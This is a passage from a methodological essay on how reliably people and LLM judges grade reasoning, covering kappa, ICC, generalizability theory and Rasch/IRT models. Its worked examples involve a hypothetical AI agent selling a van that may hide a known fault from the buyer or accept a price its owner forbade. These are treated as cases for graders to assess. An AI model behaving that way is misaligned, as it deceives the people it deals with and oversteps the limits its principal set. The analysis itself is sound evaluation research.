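Giving credit for near misses raises the kappa for the scores to 0.88 with linear weights and 0.95 with quadratic weights, if every disagreement is by one point. The linear figure is close to the 0.90 of the evenly divided label for a reason. Let $d_k$ be the share of items on which boundary *k* splits the graders, and $e_k$ the share on which it would split them by chance. Cutting the scale at that boundary produces a yes-or-no label with a kappa of $\kappa_k = 1 - d_k/e_k$, and

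$$\kappa_{\text{linear}} = 1 - \frac{\sum d_k}{\sum e_k} = \frac{\sum e_k\,\kappa_k}{\sum e_k}$$

Linear weighted kappa is thus an average of the kappas at each boundary, which in this example are 0.84, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.84. It is therefore the fairest figure to compare with the kappa of a category whose labels are split about as evenly as the grades are at those boundaries.

The example assumes that each boundary on the grading scale is as easy to apply as the boundary between the categories, which may not be true of real criteria. It is probably easier to decide whether there is a conclusion than whether thoroughness deserves a 3 or a 4. If so, exact agreement on the grade would fall below 80 percent.

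### Steps and their quality in the court cases

Grades and categories can be compared directly in the European Court study, because the law students both marked whether each step was present and scored how comprehensive it was. They also scored each whole assessment from 1 to 5 for conciseness, meaning the absence of irrelevant material. Raina and colleagues arranged material from 22 cases into 30 pairs of assessments, and the same three students judged all 60 assessments and their 240 steps.

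The students' raw agreement was lower for grades than for whether a step was present. All three agreed on a step's presence or absence for 229 of the 240 steps, or 95 percent. The published figure of 97 percent fits the average agreement between pairs of students. On the graded criteria, the students were within one point of each other 87 percent of the time for comprehensiveness and 91 percent for conciseness. Exact agreement on the grades can't be higher than these figures and is almost certainly much lower.

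The chance-corrected figures hardly differ. Fleiss' kappa was 0.14 for presence, and Krippendorff's alpha with the ordinal distance was 0.09 for comprehensiveness and 0.11 for conciseness. All three are barely above chance, and a sample of 60 assessments is too small to show whether they really differ.

Raina and colleagues say the students agreed strongly and that the coefficients are low only because nearly every answer was at the top of its scale. That is fair, but the labels for presence don't show that the students could agree that a step was missing. The published averages correspond to 13 "missing" marks out of 720, a count that also reproduces the kappa of 0.14. The students disagreed about 11 steps, each of which must have at least one such mark. That leaves only two marks, too few for all three students to have marked any step as missing, so every step they agreed about was one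 they marked as present. A program that marked every step as present would have matched 98 percent of their marks, as high as the best LLM judge's agreement with the students.

Nearly all of the 13 marks concern lawfulness or necessity. One response in the case about the prisoner's printouts suggests how such a dispute can arise, because it merged the lawfulness of the interference with the legitimacy of its aim. The LLM judges followed the students' protocol, and their instructions allow a step to share a paragraph with another. A grader therefore has to decide how much discussion of the law counts as performing the step, so the yes-or-no mark depends on a judgement of degree.

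Agreement within one point is also weaker evidence than it looks. If two graders ignored the text and each randomly gave 20 percent of the steps a 3, 40 percent a 4 and 40 percent a 5, their average score would be 4.2, about the same as the students', and they would be within one point of each other 84 percent of the time.

But the students' scores were not random. Each student separately ranked the three prompts in the same order, with the expert's prompt best and the plainest prompt worst. The chance of three random rankings all matching is 1 in 36. Each student's average for a prompt covers 80 step scores, so much of the error in single scores cancels out.

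The LLM judges agreed with each other more than the students did only on comprehensiveness, where their alpha was 0.41 against the students' 0.09. On conciseness the judges' alpha was 0.08, slightly below the students' 0.11, partly because the judges differed in severity. Compared with the students' average, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored conciseness 0.44 points higher and Claude Opus 4.7 scored it 0.54 points lower, so the two were almost a full point apart. Still, all three judges ranked the expert's prompt first on conciseness.

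### Two labels or five

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, had two people label the same answers both coarsely and finely. The answers came from Minerva-7B, an Italian and English language model. The researchers asked it questions containing a falsehood, such as "How many inhabitants does London, the capital of France, have?" When the model went along with the falsehood, they erased the direction associated with the false word from its internal activations and had it answer again. The two annotators then judged whether the new answer was better, without knowing which intervention had produced it.

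The annotators agreed on whether the answer had been corrected in 21 of 25 cases (84 percent), with a kappa of 0.68. They agreed on which of the full rubric's five labels applied (corrected, partial, unchanged, degraded or already correct) in 17 cases (68 percent), with a kappa of 0.54. One passage of the paper gives this second kappa as 0.45, but the abstract and every other passage give 0.54.

The yes-or-no answer merges four of the five labels into "not corrected". Both annotators called ten answers corrected and 11 not corrected, and they disagreed about the other four. Using all five labels added four disagreements, all among the 11 answers that neither annotator thought corrected. Exact agreement fell by 16 percentage points, and kappa fell too, even though chance agreement dropped from about 50 to about 30 percent.

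Davide and Collovà conclude that two readers can't reliably distinguish partial, unchanged and degraded answers, so they base their results on the yes-or-no distinction. This is a sensible precaution, but four extra disagreements are weak evidence for their conclusion. With 25 answers, the usual large-sample formula gives 95 percent confidence intervals of about 0.40 to 0.97 for the kappa of 0.68 and 0.28 to 0.80 for the kappa of 0.54.

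The rubric isn't purely a graded scale either. Degraded, unchanged, partial and corrected can be put in order, but "already correct" doesn't fit among them because it describes the answer before the intervention. That label was originally called "no regression", which annotators sometimes took to mean that the answer hadn't got worse. Some of the disagreement in the study may therefore have come from a badly named category, and the comparison is better evidence about the effect of the number of labels than about the effect of grading.

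In an earlier round, a language model replaced one of the two human graders. The model and the remaining human agreed more closely on whether an answer was corrected than the two humans later did (a kappa of 0.76 against 0.68), but less closely on the five labels (0.42 against 0.54). The model used only three of the five labels over fifty judgements, so a grader can ignore some labels and still agree closely with a human on whether an answer was corrected.

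### Comments on program code

Ben Sghaier, Weyssow and Sahraoui (2026), in *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness*, used an LLM judge, Llama-3.1-70B, to assess a large collection of comments that programmers wrote when reviewing a colleague's changes. The judge classified each comment by civility, type of issue (such as a bug or missing documentation) and nature (whether it prescribes a change, describes the code or asks for clarification). It also scored each comment's relevance, clarity and conciseness from 1 to 10. To check the judge, two of the researchers assessed 100 random comments and settled their differences by discussion.

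The published coefficients compare the judge with the two researchers' agreed answer, so they don't show how far the two people agreed with each other. They do cover both kinds of judgement on the same comments:

| Judgement | Possible answers | Cohen's kappa | Quadratic weighted kappa |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Civility | 2 labels | 1.00 | |
| Type | 6 labels | 0.88 | |
| Nature | 4 labels | 0.82 | |
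| Relevance | 1–10 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Conciseness | 1–10 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Clarity | 1–10 | 0.64 | 0.97 |

Agreement is mostly higher for categories than for grades on plain kappa, although relevance, a grade with nine boundaries, scores higher than nature. With quadratic weights, all three grades score higher than type and nature. Ben Sghaier and colleagues take the higher figures as proof that the disagreements on grades were mostly small. That is reasonable, but it doesn't make the grades more reliable than the categories, which get no credit for near misses.

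The perfect agreement on civility may depend on very few uncivil comments. The judge labelled 1.23 percent of the comments in the full collection uncivil, so a random sample of 100 would contain about one.

There is also reason to doubt that independent graders would reproduce the figures of 0.97 and above. Two other language models, MiniMax-M2.5 and GPT-5-nano, scored 1,668 of the comments with the same prompt. Their rank correlations with the original judge were about 0.6 for relevance, 0.5 for clarity and only 0.33 to 0.34 for conciseness. These comments were a selected subset, which may have narrowed the range of scores and lowered the correlations, but the drop is still large. Agreement was highest on relevance among all the graders, human and LLM, perhaps because a grader can check a comment against the code change it refers to, whereas conciseness is more a matter of taste.

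### One scale, very different agreement

In *FinTrace*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) found that reliability differed between criteria scored on the same five-point scale, which would be unexpected if the format itself caused disagreement. They studied AI agents that answer financial questions by calling data tools. Six annotators, working in three pairs, scored the agents' trajectories, meaning the full records of reasoning, tool calls and final answers. Each pair scored one model's trajectories without knowing which model it was, rating ten trajectories for each of three criteria from 1 to 5.

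Krippendorff's alpha was 0.979 for logical progression, 0.709 for task relevance and 0.567 for the quality of the final answer. Logical progression measures whether the tool calls follow a coherent strategy in which each step builds on the last, which is close to what evaluators usually mean by sound reasoning. Agreement on this graded judgement of reasoning was apparently nearly perfect.

The exact value is hard to accept. Within each pair, the two annotators' average scores for logical progression differ by 0.2 points. If they gave whole-number scores, they must have disagreed on at least two of their ten trajectories, or by two points on one. With a standard deviation of 1.2 points, those differences alone would limit alpha, calculated with the interval distance, to about 0.93. Half points, which at least one annotator seems to have used, would raise the limit to about 0.97. But the averages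 suggest closer agreement on logical progression than on the final answer, where they differed by 0.8 points in two of the pairs.

Cao and colleagues looked at the disagreements about final answers and found that annotators weighed completeness, clarity and numerical accuracy differently. The rubric has one score for all three. If an answer gets every figure right but addresses only half the question, a grader who cares most about accuracy may give it a 4 and one who cares most about completeness a 2. Both have understood the answer and applied the rubric, which doesn't specify how to combine the three.

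The same researchers say the annotators still agreed on which model was better, but the study's design can't show this because each annotator scored only one model. One annotator gave GPT-5.4's final answers an average of 2.40, while another gave those of a weaker model, Qwen3.5-397B, an average of 2.90. Comparing those two annotators' scores would reverse the ranking.

The financial study and the court study both used scores from 1 to 5 and a written reference to compare against, but their texts differed. The law students in the court study read one strong model's work under three prompts, and most of their scores were 4 or 5. The financial trajectories came from three models of different ability, whose average scores for logical progression ranged from 2.70 to 3.80. That wider spread would have given the financial study the higher alpha even if both groups of graders had made errors of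 the same size, so some of the gap between 0.979 and 0.09 comes from the choice of texts.

### Categories that need inference

Agreement varies as much among categories as it does among grades. In Duan and Li's peer-review data, kappa ranged from about zero for one defect to 0.94 for another, and kappa for the graded score of overall quality fell well within that range. Rarity explains part of the variation, but annotators agreed much more on unprofessional language than on bias, which was about equally rare. Annotators can see an insult in the text, but to identify bias they have to infer why the reviewer wrote it.

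Judging deceptive intent also requires that kind of inference. None of the studies above asked graders whether a model meant to mislead someone, so they give no reliability figure for that label. The closest label is the "nature" of a code-review comment, which Ben Sghaier and colleagues describe as the intent behind it. Its kappa was 0.82, the lowest of their three categories. This form of intent is easy to judge because the wording of a comment usually shows whether the reviewer is asking a question or requesting a change, whereas a deceiver words things to hide their purpose.

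Some researchers avoid a yes-or-no label for this reason. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) studies users who try to manipulate chatbots over several messages. The annotating model scores the plausibility of an innocent reading and a hostile reading of the conversation separately, each from 1 to 10, and then rates the overall risk. A conversation that fits both readings can then get two middling scores instead of an arbitrary yes or no.

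How often graders agree about intent will depend heavily on what they can see. A grader who reads the van agent's reasoning mainly has to decide whether keeping quiet counts as misleading. A grader who sees only the agent's message to the buyer must guess whether it knew about the fault and left it out on purpose.

The number of borderline transcripts matters just as much. Suppose graders always agree on clear cases and disagree on half of the borderline ones. If ten of 100 transcripts are borderline, they agree on 95 percent. If 40 are borderline, they agree on 80 percent, the same as for the five-point score in the earlier example, even though there is still only one boundary. If half the labels are yes, kappa falls from 0.90 to 0.60. Intent will look like a reliable label if the agents in a set of transcripts either announce a deception or have nothing to hide, but that result won't hold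 for transcripts full of tactful omissions.

How well graders agree on a grade depends a lot on whether the quality has a single meaning. Two careful readers of the van transcript would probably arrive at similar counts for "number of the buyer's possible reactions that the agent considers", which is a graded measure of depth. To grade "strategic quality", they have to decide how much a good opening price makes up for having no plan if the buyer starts the engine cold, and they can disagree about that even when they agree on every fact in the transcript. If the agent's reasoning is hidden, an evaluator can expect better agreement on the count than on the intent label, but if the agent has written down its plan, agreement on the intent label should be better than on strategic quality.

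## Why do careful people grade the same reasoning differently?

People who have training, a detailed rubric and several days for the work still disagree about grades, and statistics can remove only some of their disagreement. Haste or a vague question might explain why one grader gives the van agent's strategy a 4 and another gives it a 2, but these aren't the only possible causes.

### Fifteen graders and 64 intelligence reports

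Some of the best evidence comes from intelligence analysis. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, the US government set standards for analysts' reasoning in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). Officials check reports against these standards using a 26-page rubric with nine criteria, such as explaining uncertainty, considering alternatives and arguing logically. Most criteria have four levels, from poor (0) to excellent (3).

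The SWARM Project, a research group at the University of Melbourne, published a test of this rubric in 2019. It hired 15 people to grade 64 reports on four invented intelligence problems. All 15 had marked essays before and held or were studying for a research degree. Each problem came with all the information needed to solve it, so the graders did not need outside knowledge. The researchers left out the criterion on how a report explains changes from earlier analyses, because there were none.

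The 15 graders trained for two hours. They read the rubric and asked questions, then split into groups of three. Each grader scored a sample report alone, and each group then agreed on joint scores. All 15 discussed where the groups had interpreted the criteria differently until they agreed. They repeated this with two more reports, then each scored a fourth alone so that the trainer could check whether their standards had converged. They graded the 64 reports over four working days, under supervision, in random order and without discussing them.

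The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) for absolute agreement was 0.366 for a single grader's total score. If none of the disagreement came from some graders being harsher than others, and the scores were normally distributed, two graders would put a random pair of reports in the same order about 62 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance. The ICC was 0.608 for the average of three graders and 0.897 for the average of all 15. The reports probably differed enough to tell apart, because ratings of 40 of them by users of the platform where they were written ranged from 10 to 85 out of 100.

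Much of the disagreement came from one criterion, the use of effective visual information "where appropriate". Dropping it raised the ICC for three graders from 0.608 to 0.759, about as much as doubling the number of graders to six would have (0.768). The criterion's wording may be the cause, because a grader has to decide whether a short report with no chart deserves a 0 for lacking one or a 3 for not needing one. In a simple total, that difference counts as much as the difference between poor and excellent logic. The researchers dropped the criterion after seeing the scores, so the gain might be smaller with new reports.

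Tim van Gelder, a member of the project, cautions that outsiders don't know how reliable the rubric is on real intelligence reports. Officials are supposed to use it as a team, with two raters agreeing on an evaluation and a third checking it.

### Readers from six professions

The Melbourne graders had a common rubric. An older experiment shows how much educated readers can disagree without one. In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) had 53 people grade 300 papers by first-year college students on a nine-point scale. The readers were English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. The researchers deliberately let them use their own standards.

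Of the 300 papers, 94 percent received at least seven of the nine possible grades, and none received fewer than five. These figures exaggerate the disagreement, because with 53 readers a few unusual grades are enough to produce them. If the grades for a middling paper had a standard deviation of only 1.5 points, it would typically receive seven or eight different ones. The median correlation between two readers, 0.31, is a fairer measure of agreement. By the same calculation as before, it means two readers would order a random pair of papers the same way about 60 percent of the time.

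That is close to the figure for the Melbourne graders, but the comparison is rough. The papers and scales were different, and the Melbourne ICC, unlike a correlation, reflects differences in how severely graders mark.

Diederich and colleagues then looked for groups of readers whose grades rose and fell together across the papers. Torgerson and Green (1950), in *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, had tried this with 20 readers and 38 essays. They found one large factor that the readers shared and three weak group factors, which they thought might be due to chance. With more readers and papers, Diederich and colleagues again found a substantial core of agreement and five "schools of thought". Haswell (2014), in *Paul B. Diederich?*, lists the five factors as ideas, mechanics, organization, wording and flavor.

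The schools did not simply match the readers' professions. Readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another, so there was no sign that lawyers or scientists had a standard of their own. More than half of the variability in grades was random or peculiar to one reader rather than shared by a school, so much of the disagreement would have remained even if all 53 readers had given ideas and mechanics the same relative weight.

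Diederich later turned the five factors into a marking scale with eight weighted criteria. Critics, including Haswell in earlier work, accused the 1961 study of reducing writing to a few numbers. Haswell has since read Diederich's unpublished papers and now thinks this criticism was partly unfair, because Diederich meant the scale to give teachers a "common vocabulary" for resolving their differences.

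### Arguments, where disagreement is normal

Grading an argument resembles grading an AI agent's reasoning more than grading a whole essay does. *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) divides argument quality into 15 dimensions. The main ones are cogency (acceptable premises that support the conclusion), effectiveness (persuading the audience) and reasonableness (helping to resolve the issue). In a pilot, seven of the researchers graded 20 comments, and Krippendorff's alpha was no higher than 0.22 on any dimension. After they discussed the results and refined the guidelines, three annotators scored 320 arguments from debate websites.

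Agreement was better but still modest. For the two annotators who agreed most on each dimension, alpha was 0.51 for overall quality, 0.44 for cogency and 0.26 for emotional appeal. Choosing the best pair each time inflates these figures. Wachsmuth and colleagues also point out that at least two of the three annotators gave the same score in 87.5 to 98 percent of cases. But if three people chose at random on a three-point scale, at least two would match 78 percent of the time.

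Simplifying the question does not necessarily make graders agree more. Gretz and colleagues asked crowd workers which arguments they would recommend to a friend for use in a speech. *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment* (2020) reports an average kappa of only 0.12 for the workers' agreement. The question was probably easy to understand, but each worker had to imagine a friend, a speech and an audience.

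In *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments*, Wachsmuth and Werner (2020) trained a program on the 2017 scores and found that the human annotators differed more from each other than from the program. This doesn't make the program a better judge. If annotators' scores scatter independently around a common average, the mean squared gap between two annotators is twice that between one annotator and the average, so a program that has learned to predict the average will be closer to each annotator than they are to one another.

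Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 103 datasets in *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* and describe agreement on argument quality as generally moderate. They argue that several assessments of an argument can be valid at once, though they accept that some disagreement has other causes. They also argue that researchers should publish each annotator's scores, which only 24 of the datasets include. An average hides disagreement, because a 3 might mean that everyone found an argument middling, or that half found it excellent and half hopeless.

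### What training buys

Psychologists have a graded measure of reasoning, called integrative complexity, on which trained people agree well. Peter Suedfeld, Philip Tetlock and others have used it to study texts such as political leaders' speeches. Coders score each passage from 1 to 7. A passage scores 1 if it takes a single view of the matter, 3 if it recognises at least two perspectives or dimensions, 5 if it also connects them, and 7 if it explains the connections by an overarching principle. The even scores are for passages that only hint at the next level. Trainees practise on passages that experts have already scored, and they usually qualify by reaching a correlation of at least 0.85 with the experts on a test set.

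The van agent's three sentences would score low, since in them the agent considers only how to get a good price. The longer version, in which the agent weighs several consequences before choosing to disclose the fault, might score a 5. Because coders score the structure of the thinking and not its correctness, the score would be the same if the agent put the repair at $120 instead of $1,200, or ended by accepting the $7,000 that the owner had forbidden.

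Training therefore makes agreement possible partly by telling coders what to ignore. The scale measures one kind of depth well, but an evaluator who used it to grade strategy would get reliable scores for something other than strategy. The qualifying test also excludes people who can't learn to see passages as the experts do, so high published agreement doesn't show that ordinary careful readers would agree. Some argument-quality researchers select more directly by excluding annotators whose labels are inconsistent with the others', as they did in three of the datasets that Romberg and colleagues reviewed.

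Graders can agree closely on quality without a seven-point theory of complexity. In *A School Student Essay Corpus for Analyzing Interactions of Argumentative Structure* (2024), two annotators graded several aspects of 120 essays, with alpha ranging from 0.77 for relevance to 0.95. They agreed most on content and style, and somewhat less on relevance and structure. However, two annotators who work closely together can develop a shared standard that a third person wouldn't have.

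Students grading with a broad rubric agreed more when they had first practised together, according to two experiments in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, 2018). Both tested the ICD 203 rubric on postgraduate students in London. In the first, 41 students read the rubric for about half an hour and then graded up to two reports each. The ICC for the combined scores of three graders was 0.294. In the second, 36 other students first spent 45 minutes in groups of two or three agreeing on scores for a practice report, and the ICC was 0.612.

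The improvement is uncertain because the second ICC is based on ten reports, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.10 to 0.89. The students who had practised together also graded the same report afterwards. If one group had agreed on a lenient standard, all its members would have given their report high scores, and the ICC would have counted that leniency as a real difference between reports. The average gap between two graders' totals fell only from 5.4 points to 4.1.

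Marcoci and colleagues call the effect of training on a single grader negligible, and found that it helped with some criteria more than others. After practice, students agreed more about how a report expressed uncertainty, considered alternatives, discussed implications and used visuals. They still disagreed substantially about the report's sources, the accuracy of its judgements, and whether its argument was clear and logical, which is usually what evaluators of reasoning care about most.

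### Where the disagreement comes from

The simplest cause is that some graders are more severe than others, but graders seldom differ by the same amount on every item. One of the 2017 annotators scored an argument for banning plastic water bottles lower than another did on 13 of the 15 dimensions and the same on the other two. The gap was two points on effectiveness and arrangement, so severity alone doesn't explain the difference.

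Two graders who are equally strict on average may still draw the boundaries between grades in different places. One gives a 4 to any agent that has planned its concessions, while the other also requires a plan for the buyer's likely objections. The second may be more generous lower on the scale and give a 2 where the first gives a 1. Some of the Melbourne graders said they had trouble separating "fair" from "good". A report with one sentence of detail clearly gave little, but one with three or four sentences fell between the two descriptions.

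Some graders avoid extreme scores. A cautious grader gives a reckless van sale a 2 and a brilliant one a 4, while a bolder colleague gives them a 1 and a 5. In their pilot, Wachsmuth and colleagues found that annotators seldom chose 1 or 4 on a four-point scale, so they used three points for the main study. A three-point scale encourages clear decisions, but a good argument and an outstanding one may get the same score.

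In a halo effect, a grader's impression of one quality affects the scores for others. If the van agent writes in orderly, confident paragraphs, a grader may credit it with a better strategy than it has. Halo is hard to prove because good qualities often occur together. In the 2017 data, an annotator's scores for cogency and effectiveness had an average correlation of 0.81, but some correlation is expected because a cogent argument should be more persuasive. One test is to correlate one grader's scores for cogency with another grader's scores for effectiveness. If that correlation is much lower than the correlation between one grader's own scores for the two qualities, after allowing for the graders' ordinary disagreement on each quality, halo is a likely reason.

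Graders can also agree on every part of a plan but weigh the parts differently, as the two van graders did with the planned concessions and the cold start. The Melbourne graders reported a similar difficulty because the rubric had no rule for combining the criteria. Van Gelder notes that if the scores are added up, a report can compensate for terrible logic by being excellent in every other way.

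Changing the weights can change reliability even if nobody changes a grade. In their first experiment, Marcoci and colleagues also combined the students' grades with extra weight on evidence and reasoning. The ICC fell from 0.294 to about 0, and in the second experiment from 0.612 to 0.491. The samples are too small to show which weighting is more reliable in general, but a drop is plausible because the students disagreed substantially about the logic and the sources.

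In some disagreements, one grader is wrong because they missed an error. If the agent puts the repair at $120 and only one grader compares that with the $1,200 given earlier, their scores for correctness will differ even if they agree on standards. Omissions are easier to miss than false figures. Van Gelder observes that to judge whether a report considered the right alternatives, a grader must first think of them, which can be as much work as writing the report.

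Finally, the text may support two readings. The van agent writes, "We should settle above $8,000." This is sensible as a forecast, but as a limit it means that the agent would refuse $7,900 although the owner would accept $7,500, which is a worse strategy. *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (2020) describes a real post that opens with an ironic apology. One annotator missed the irony and scored the argument as very weak in effectiveness, another thought the irony made it highly effective, and a third was in between. The first annotator may simply have made a mistake, but the van agent's sentence doesn't show which reading is right.

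### Splitting up the variance

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed, estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each part of the grading process. Suppose three graders score the strategy in four van sales:

| Transcript | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C | Mean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
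| 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Mean | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The analysis of variance gives mean squares of 2 for transcripts, 4 for graders and 0.67 for what is left. The variance components follow from these:

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{items}} = \frac{2 - 0.67}{3} = 0.44, \qquad \hat\sigma^2_{\text{graders}} = \frac{4 - 0.67}{4} = 0.83, \qquad \hat\sigma^2_{\text{remainder}} = 0.67$$

Only 23 percent of the variance in scores comes from differences between the transcripts. Differences in the graders' severity account for another 43 percent, since C is on average two points stricter than A. Neither explains the remaining 34 percent. Correcting perfectly for severity would raise the reliability of one grader's score only from 0.23 to 0.40.

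All of the remainder comes from transcripts 2 and 3. A prefers transcript 2 by two points, B prefers transcript 3 by two points, and C scores them equally. Perhaps the agent in transcript 2 bargains well but has no plan for a cold start, while the agent in transcript 3 has such a plan but opens too low. A and B would then disagree because they weigh price and preparation differently, which is called an interaction between grader and item. But the difference could also be random error, for example if A was tired. As Stanford AIMS Lab explains, one score from each grader for each transcript isn't enough to separate the two. To do that, the graders would have to score the same transcripts again without remembering their first scores. The remainder would be mostly interaction if A and B kept their preferences, and mostly error if their preferences changed at random.

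The theory also helps an evaluator decide what to collect. Suppose the aim is to compare AI models, each tested on *T* tasks and scored by *G* graders. Stanford AIMS Lab divides the error *E* that affects the models' ranking into three parts:

$$E = \frac{V_{\text{tasks}}}{T} + \frac{V_{\text{graders}}}{G} + \frac{V_{\text{rest}}}{TG}$$

Here $V_{\text{tasks}}$ is the variance due to models doing unusually well or badly on particular tasks, and $V_{\text{graders}}$ is the variance due to graders' preferences for particular models. The last term covers everything else, including random error. Adding tasks doesn't reduce the middle term. Reliability is the variance between models divided by the sum of that variance and *E*. If the variance between models is 0.30 and the three values of *V* are 0.40, 0.10 and 0.60, reliability with one grader and 20 tasks is 0.67. Increasing the tasks to 100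 raises it only to 0.73, whereas using three graders on the original 20 tasks raises it to 0.83.

### Adjusting for severity

Generalizability theory shows how large the severity problem is but does not adjust anyone's score. The many-facet Rasch model, which John Michael Linacre introduced in 1989, does. It estimates a quality $\theta_i$ for each transcript and a severity $\lambda_g$ for each grader. In its simplest form,

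$$\ln\frac{P(\text{score } k)}{P(\text{score } k-1)} = \theta_i - \lambda_g - \tau_k$$

where $\tau_k$ is the difficulty of the step from score *k* − 1 to score *k*. Suppose a transcript is exactly at the step from 3 to 4 for a grader of average severity, which is 0 by convention. That grader is equally likely to give a 3 or a 4. For a grader whose severity is 1, the odds of a 4 against a 3 are $e^{-1}$, or 0.37, so the probability of a 4, given that the score is one of the two, is 27 percent. The model uses such differences to estimate what an average grader would have given.

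This works only if the graders' transcripts overlap, directly or through other graders. Without overlap, as in the financial study, low scores could come from a strict grader or a weak model. Randomly assigning transcripts to graders is a partial substitute, because each grader should then get work of about the same average quality. The method measures each grader's severity relative to the other graders, so it can't show whether all of them are too strict.

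A more flexible version gives each grader a separate set of steps. It can adjust for a grader who avoids 1s and 5s or who draws the line between 3 and 4 in an unusual place, but it needs many scores from each grader to estimate the steps. Other disagreements appear as scores that are improbable under the model. An evaluator can use fit statistics to find those scores, but not to determine which grader was right.

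| Source of disagreement | Where the variance analysis puts it | Whether the Rasch model can adjust for it |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Graders | Yes, relative to the other graders |
| Different boundaries | Mostly the remainder | Only with separate steps for each grader |
| Avoiding extreme scores | Mostly the remainder | Only with separate steps for each grader |
| Halo | Items if graders share it, otherwise the remainder | No |
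| Different weights | Interaction | No, though poor fit may reveal it |
| Missed errors | Interaction or error | No |
| Ambiguous text | Interaction or error | No |

Shared halo is the most misleading entry in the table because it raises reliability. If the same fluent prose impresses all the graders, the variance analysis counts their shared error as a real difference between transcripts.

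## How reliable are language models as graders of reasoning?

The best LLM judges give nearly the same scores when they grade the same work again, and on some tasks they agree with a panel of experts about as well as another expert would. But different judges can make the same errors, often by scoring too generously, so repeating runs or adding a second judge may not reveal them. Much of the evidence comes from judges that scored summaries, chat replies and stories, though mathematical proofs and reports of AI systems deceiving their users are closer to what evaluators of reasoning want to grade.

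### Does a judge give the same answer twice?

A language model usually picks each token at random from those it calculates to be likely. An LLM judge can therefore read the van transcript twice, with the same instructions, and give the agent's strategy a 4 the first time and a 2 the second. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open-weight models (ones anyone can download) three times each on the same material. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha between the runs for two categorical judgements.

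| Judge | Does the summary agree with the article? (yes or no) | Which chatbot did better? (A, B or tie) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled version | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Even Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3 percent of the chatbot comparisons. When the judges scored summaries from 1 to 5, DeepSeek and Qwen gave fairly stable scores for coherence and factual consistency, but all three judges were unstable on fluency. So judges can be unstable on categorical questions and fairly stable on some graded ones.

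Instability limits how well a judge can agree with anyone else. If two runs of a judge correlate at *r*, a single run can't be expected to correlate with human labels at more than $\sqrt{r}$, because the random part of its output is unrelated to the text. Llama's runs correlate at 0.33, so its limit is about 0.57.

Evaluators can remove the randomness by making the model always take the most likely token. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that this slightly lowered accuracy on the yes-or-no question, and conclude that self-consistency trades off against performance. Accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points for Llama, 0.5 for DeepSeek and 0.2 for Qwen. This is thin evidence for a trade-off, because no drop exceeded one standard deviation of the judge's ordinary variation between runs. A judge with sampling turned off seems to be about as accurate as a single ordinary run. Taking the majority answer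 of three runs did better, by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

It isn't clear how people would compare. As Haldar and Hockenmaier point out, benchmarks don't record whether human graders would repeat their own labels.

### When only the wording changes

Turning sampling off helps a judge repeat its score only if the prompt stays the same. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) turned it off and tested three trivially edited versions of the judges' instructions, one with a few typing errors, one with extra line breaks, and one with synonyms for five of the words. Any change in the scores should then come from the edits.

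Item response theory is a family of models that exam boards use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of the questions from the same set of answers. Choi and colleagues put the texts being judged in the students' place and the versions of the instructions in the questions' place. Their graded response model gives the probability that version *p* of the instructions produces a score of at least *k* for text *j*:

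$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_p(\theta_j - b_{pk})}}$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the quality of the text and $b_{pk}$ is the quality at which a score of *k* or more becomes more likely than not. The discrimination $a_p$ sets how sharply the probability rises around $b_{pk}$. Unlike the simplest Rasch model, this one lets each version of the instructions have its own boundaries $b_{pk}$ and discrimination $a_p$.

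Suppose the boundaries for scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5 are at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and a van transcript has a quality of 1. If discrimination is 2, the transcript gets a 4 about 46 percent of the time and a 1 or a 2 only about 5 percent of the time. If discrimination is 0.5, with the same boundaries, it gets a 5 about 44 percent of the time and a 1 about 22 percent of the time. The scores of a judge with such low discrimination depend very little on the text, even though the judge isn't too strict or too lenient.

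Choi and colleagues calculate two diagnostics that need no human scores. For prompt consistency, they measure how widely estimated quality varies among texts with the same score, then how much that spread differs between the four versions of the instructions. They accept a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) below 0.10. Marginal reliability is the share of variance in the estimates that reflects differences between texts and not uncertainty about each one:

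$$\rho = \frac{\text{Var}(\hat\theta_j)}{\text{Var}(\hat\theta_j) + \text{average uncertainty}}$$

They accept a value above 0.7.

Neither diagnostic is enough alone. If all four versions produced equally random scores, the spread within each score would be large but about the same for every version, so the judge would pass on prompt consistency. Marginal reliability should detect this randomness. But the model estimates quality from the judge's own scores, so a judge that scored texts purely by length could still have excellent marginal reliability.

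None of the seven judges met both thresholds on every criterion. GPT-4o came close on summaries, with a coefficient of variation of 0.05 or 0.06 for relevance, factual consistency and fluency, but 0.29 for coherence. The smaller GPT-4o-mini had a coefficient of 0.92 for factual consistency, so trivial edits changed how precisely its scores separated good summaries from bad ones.

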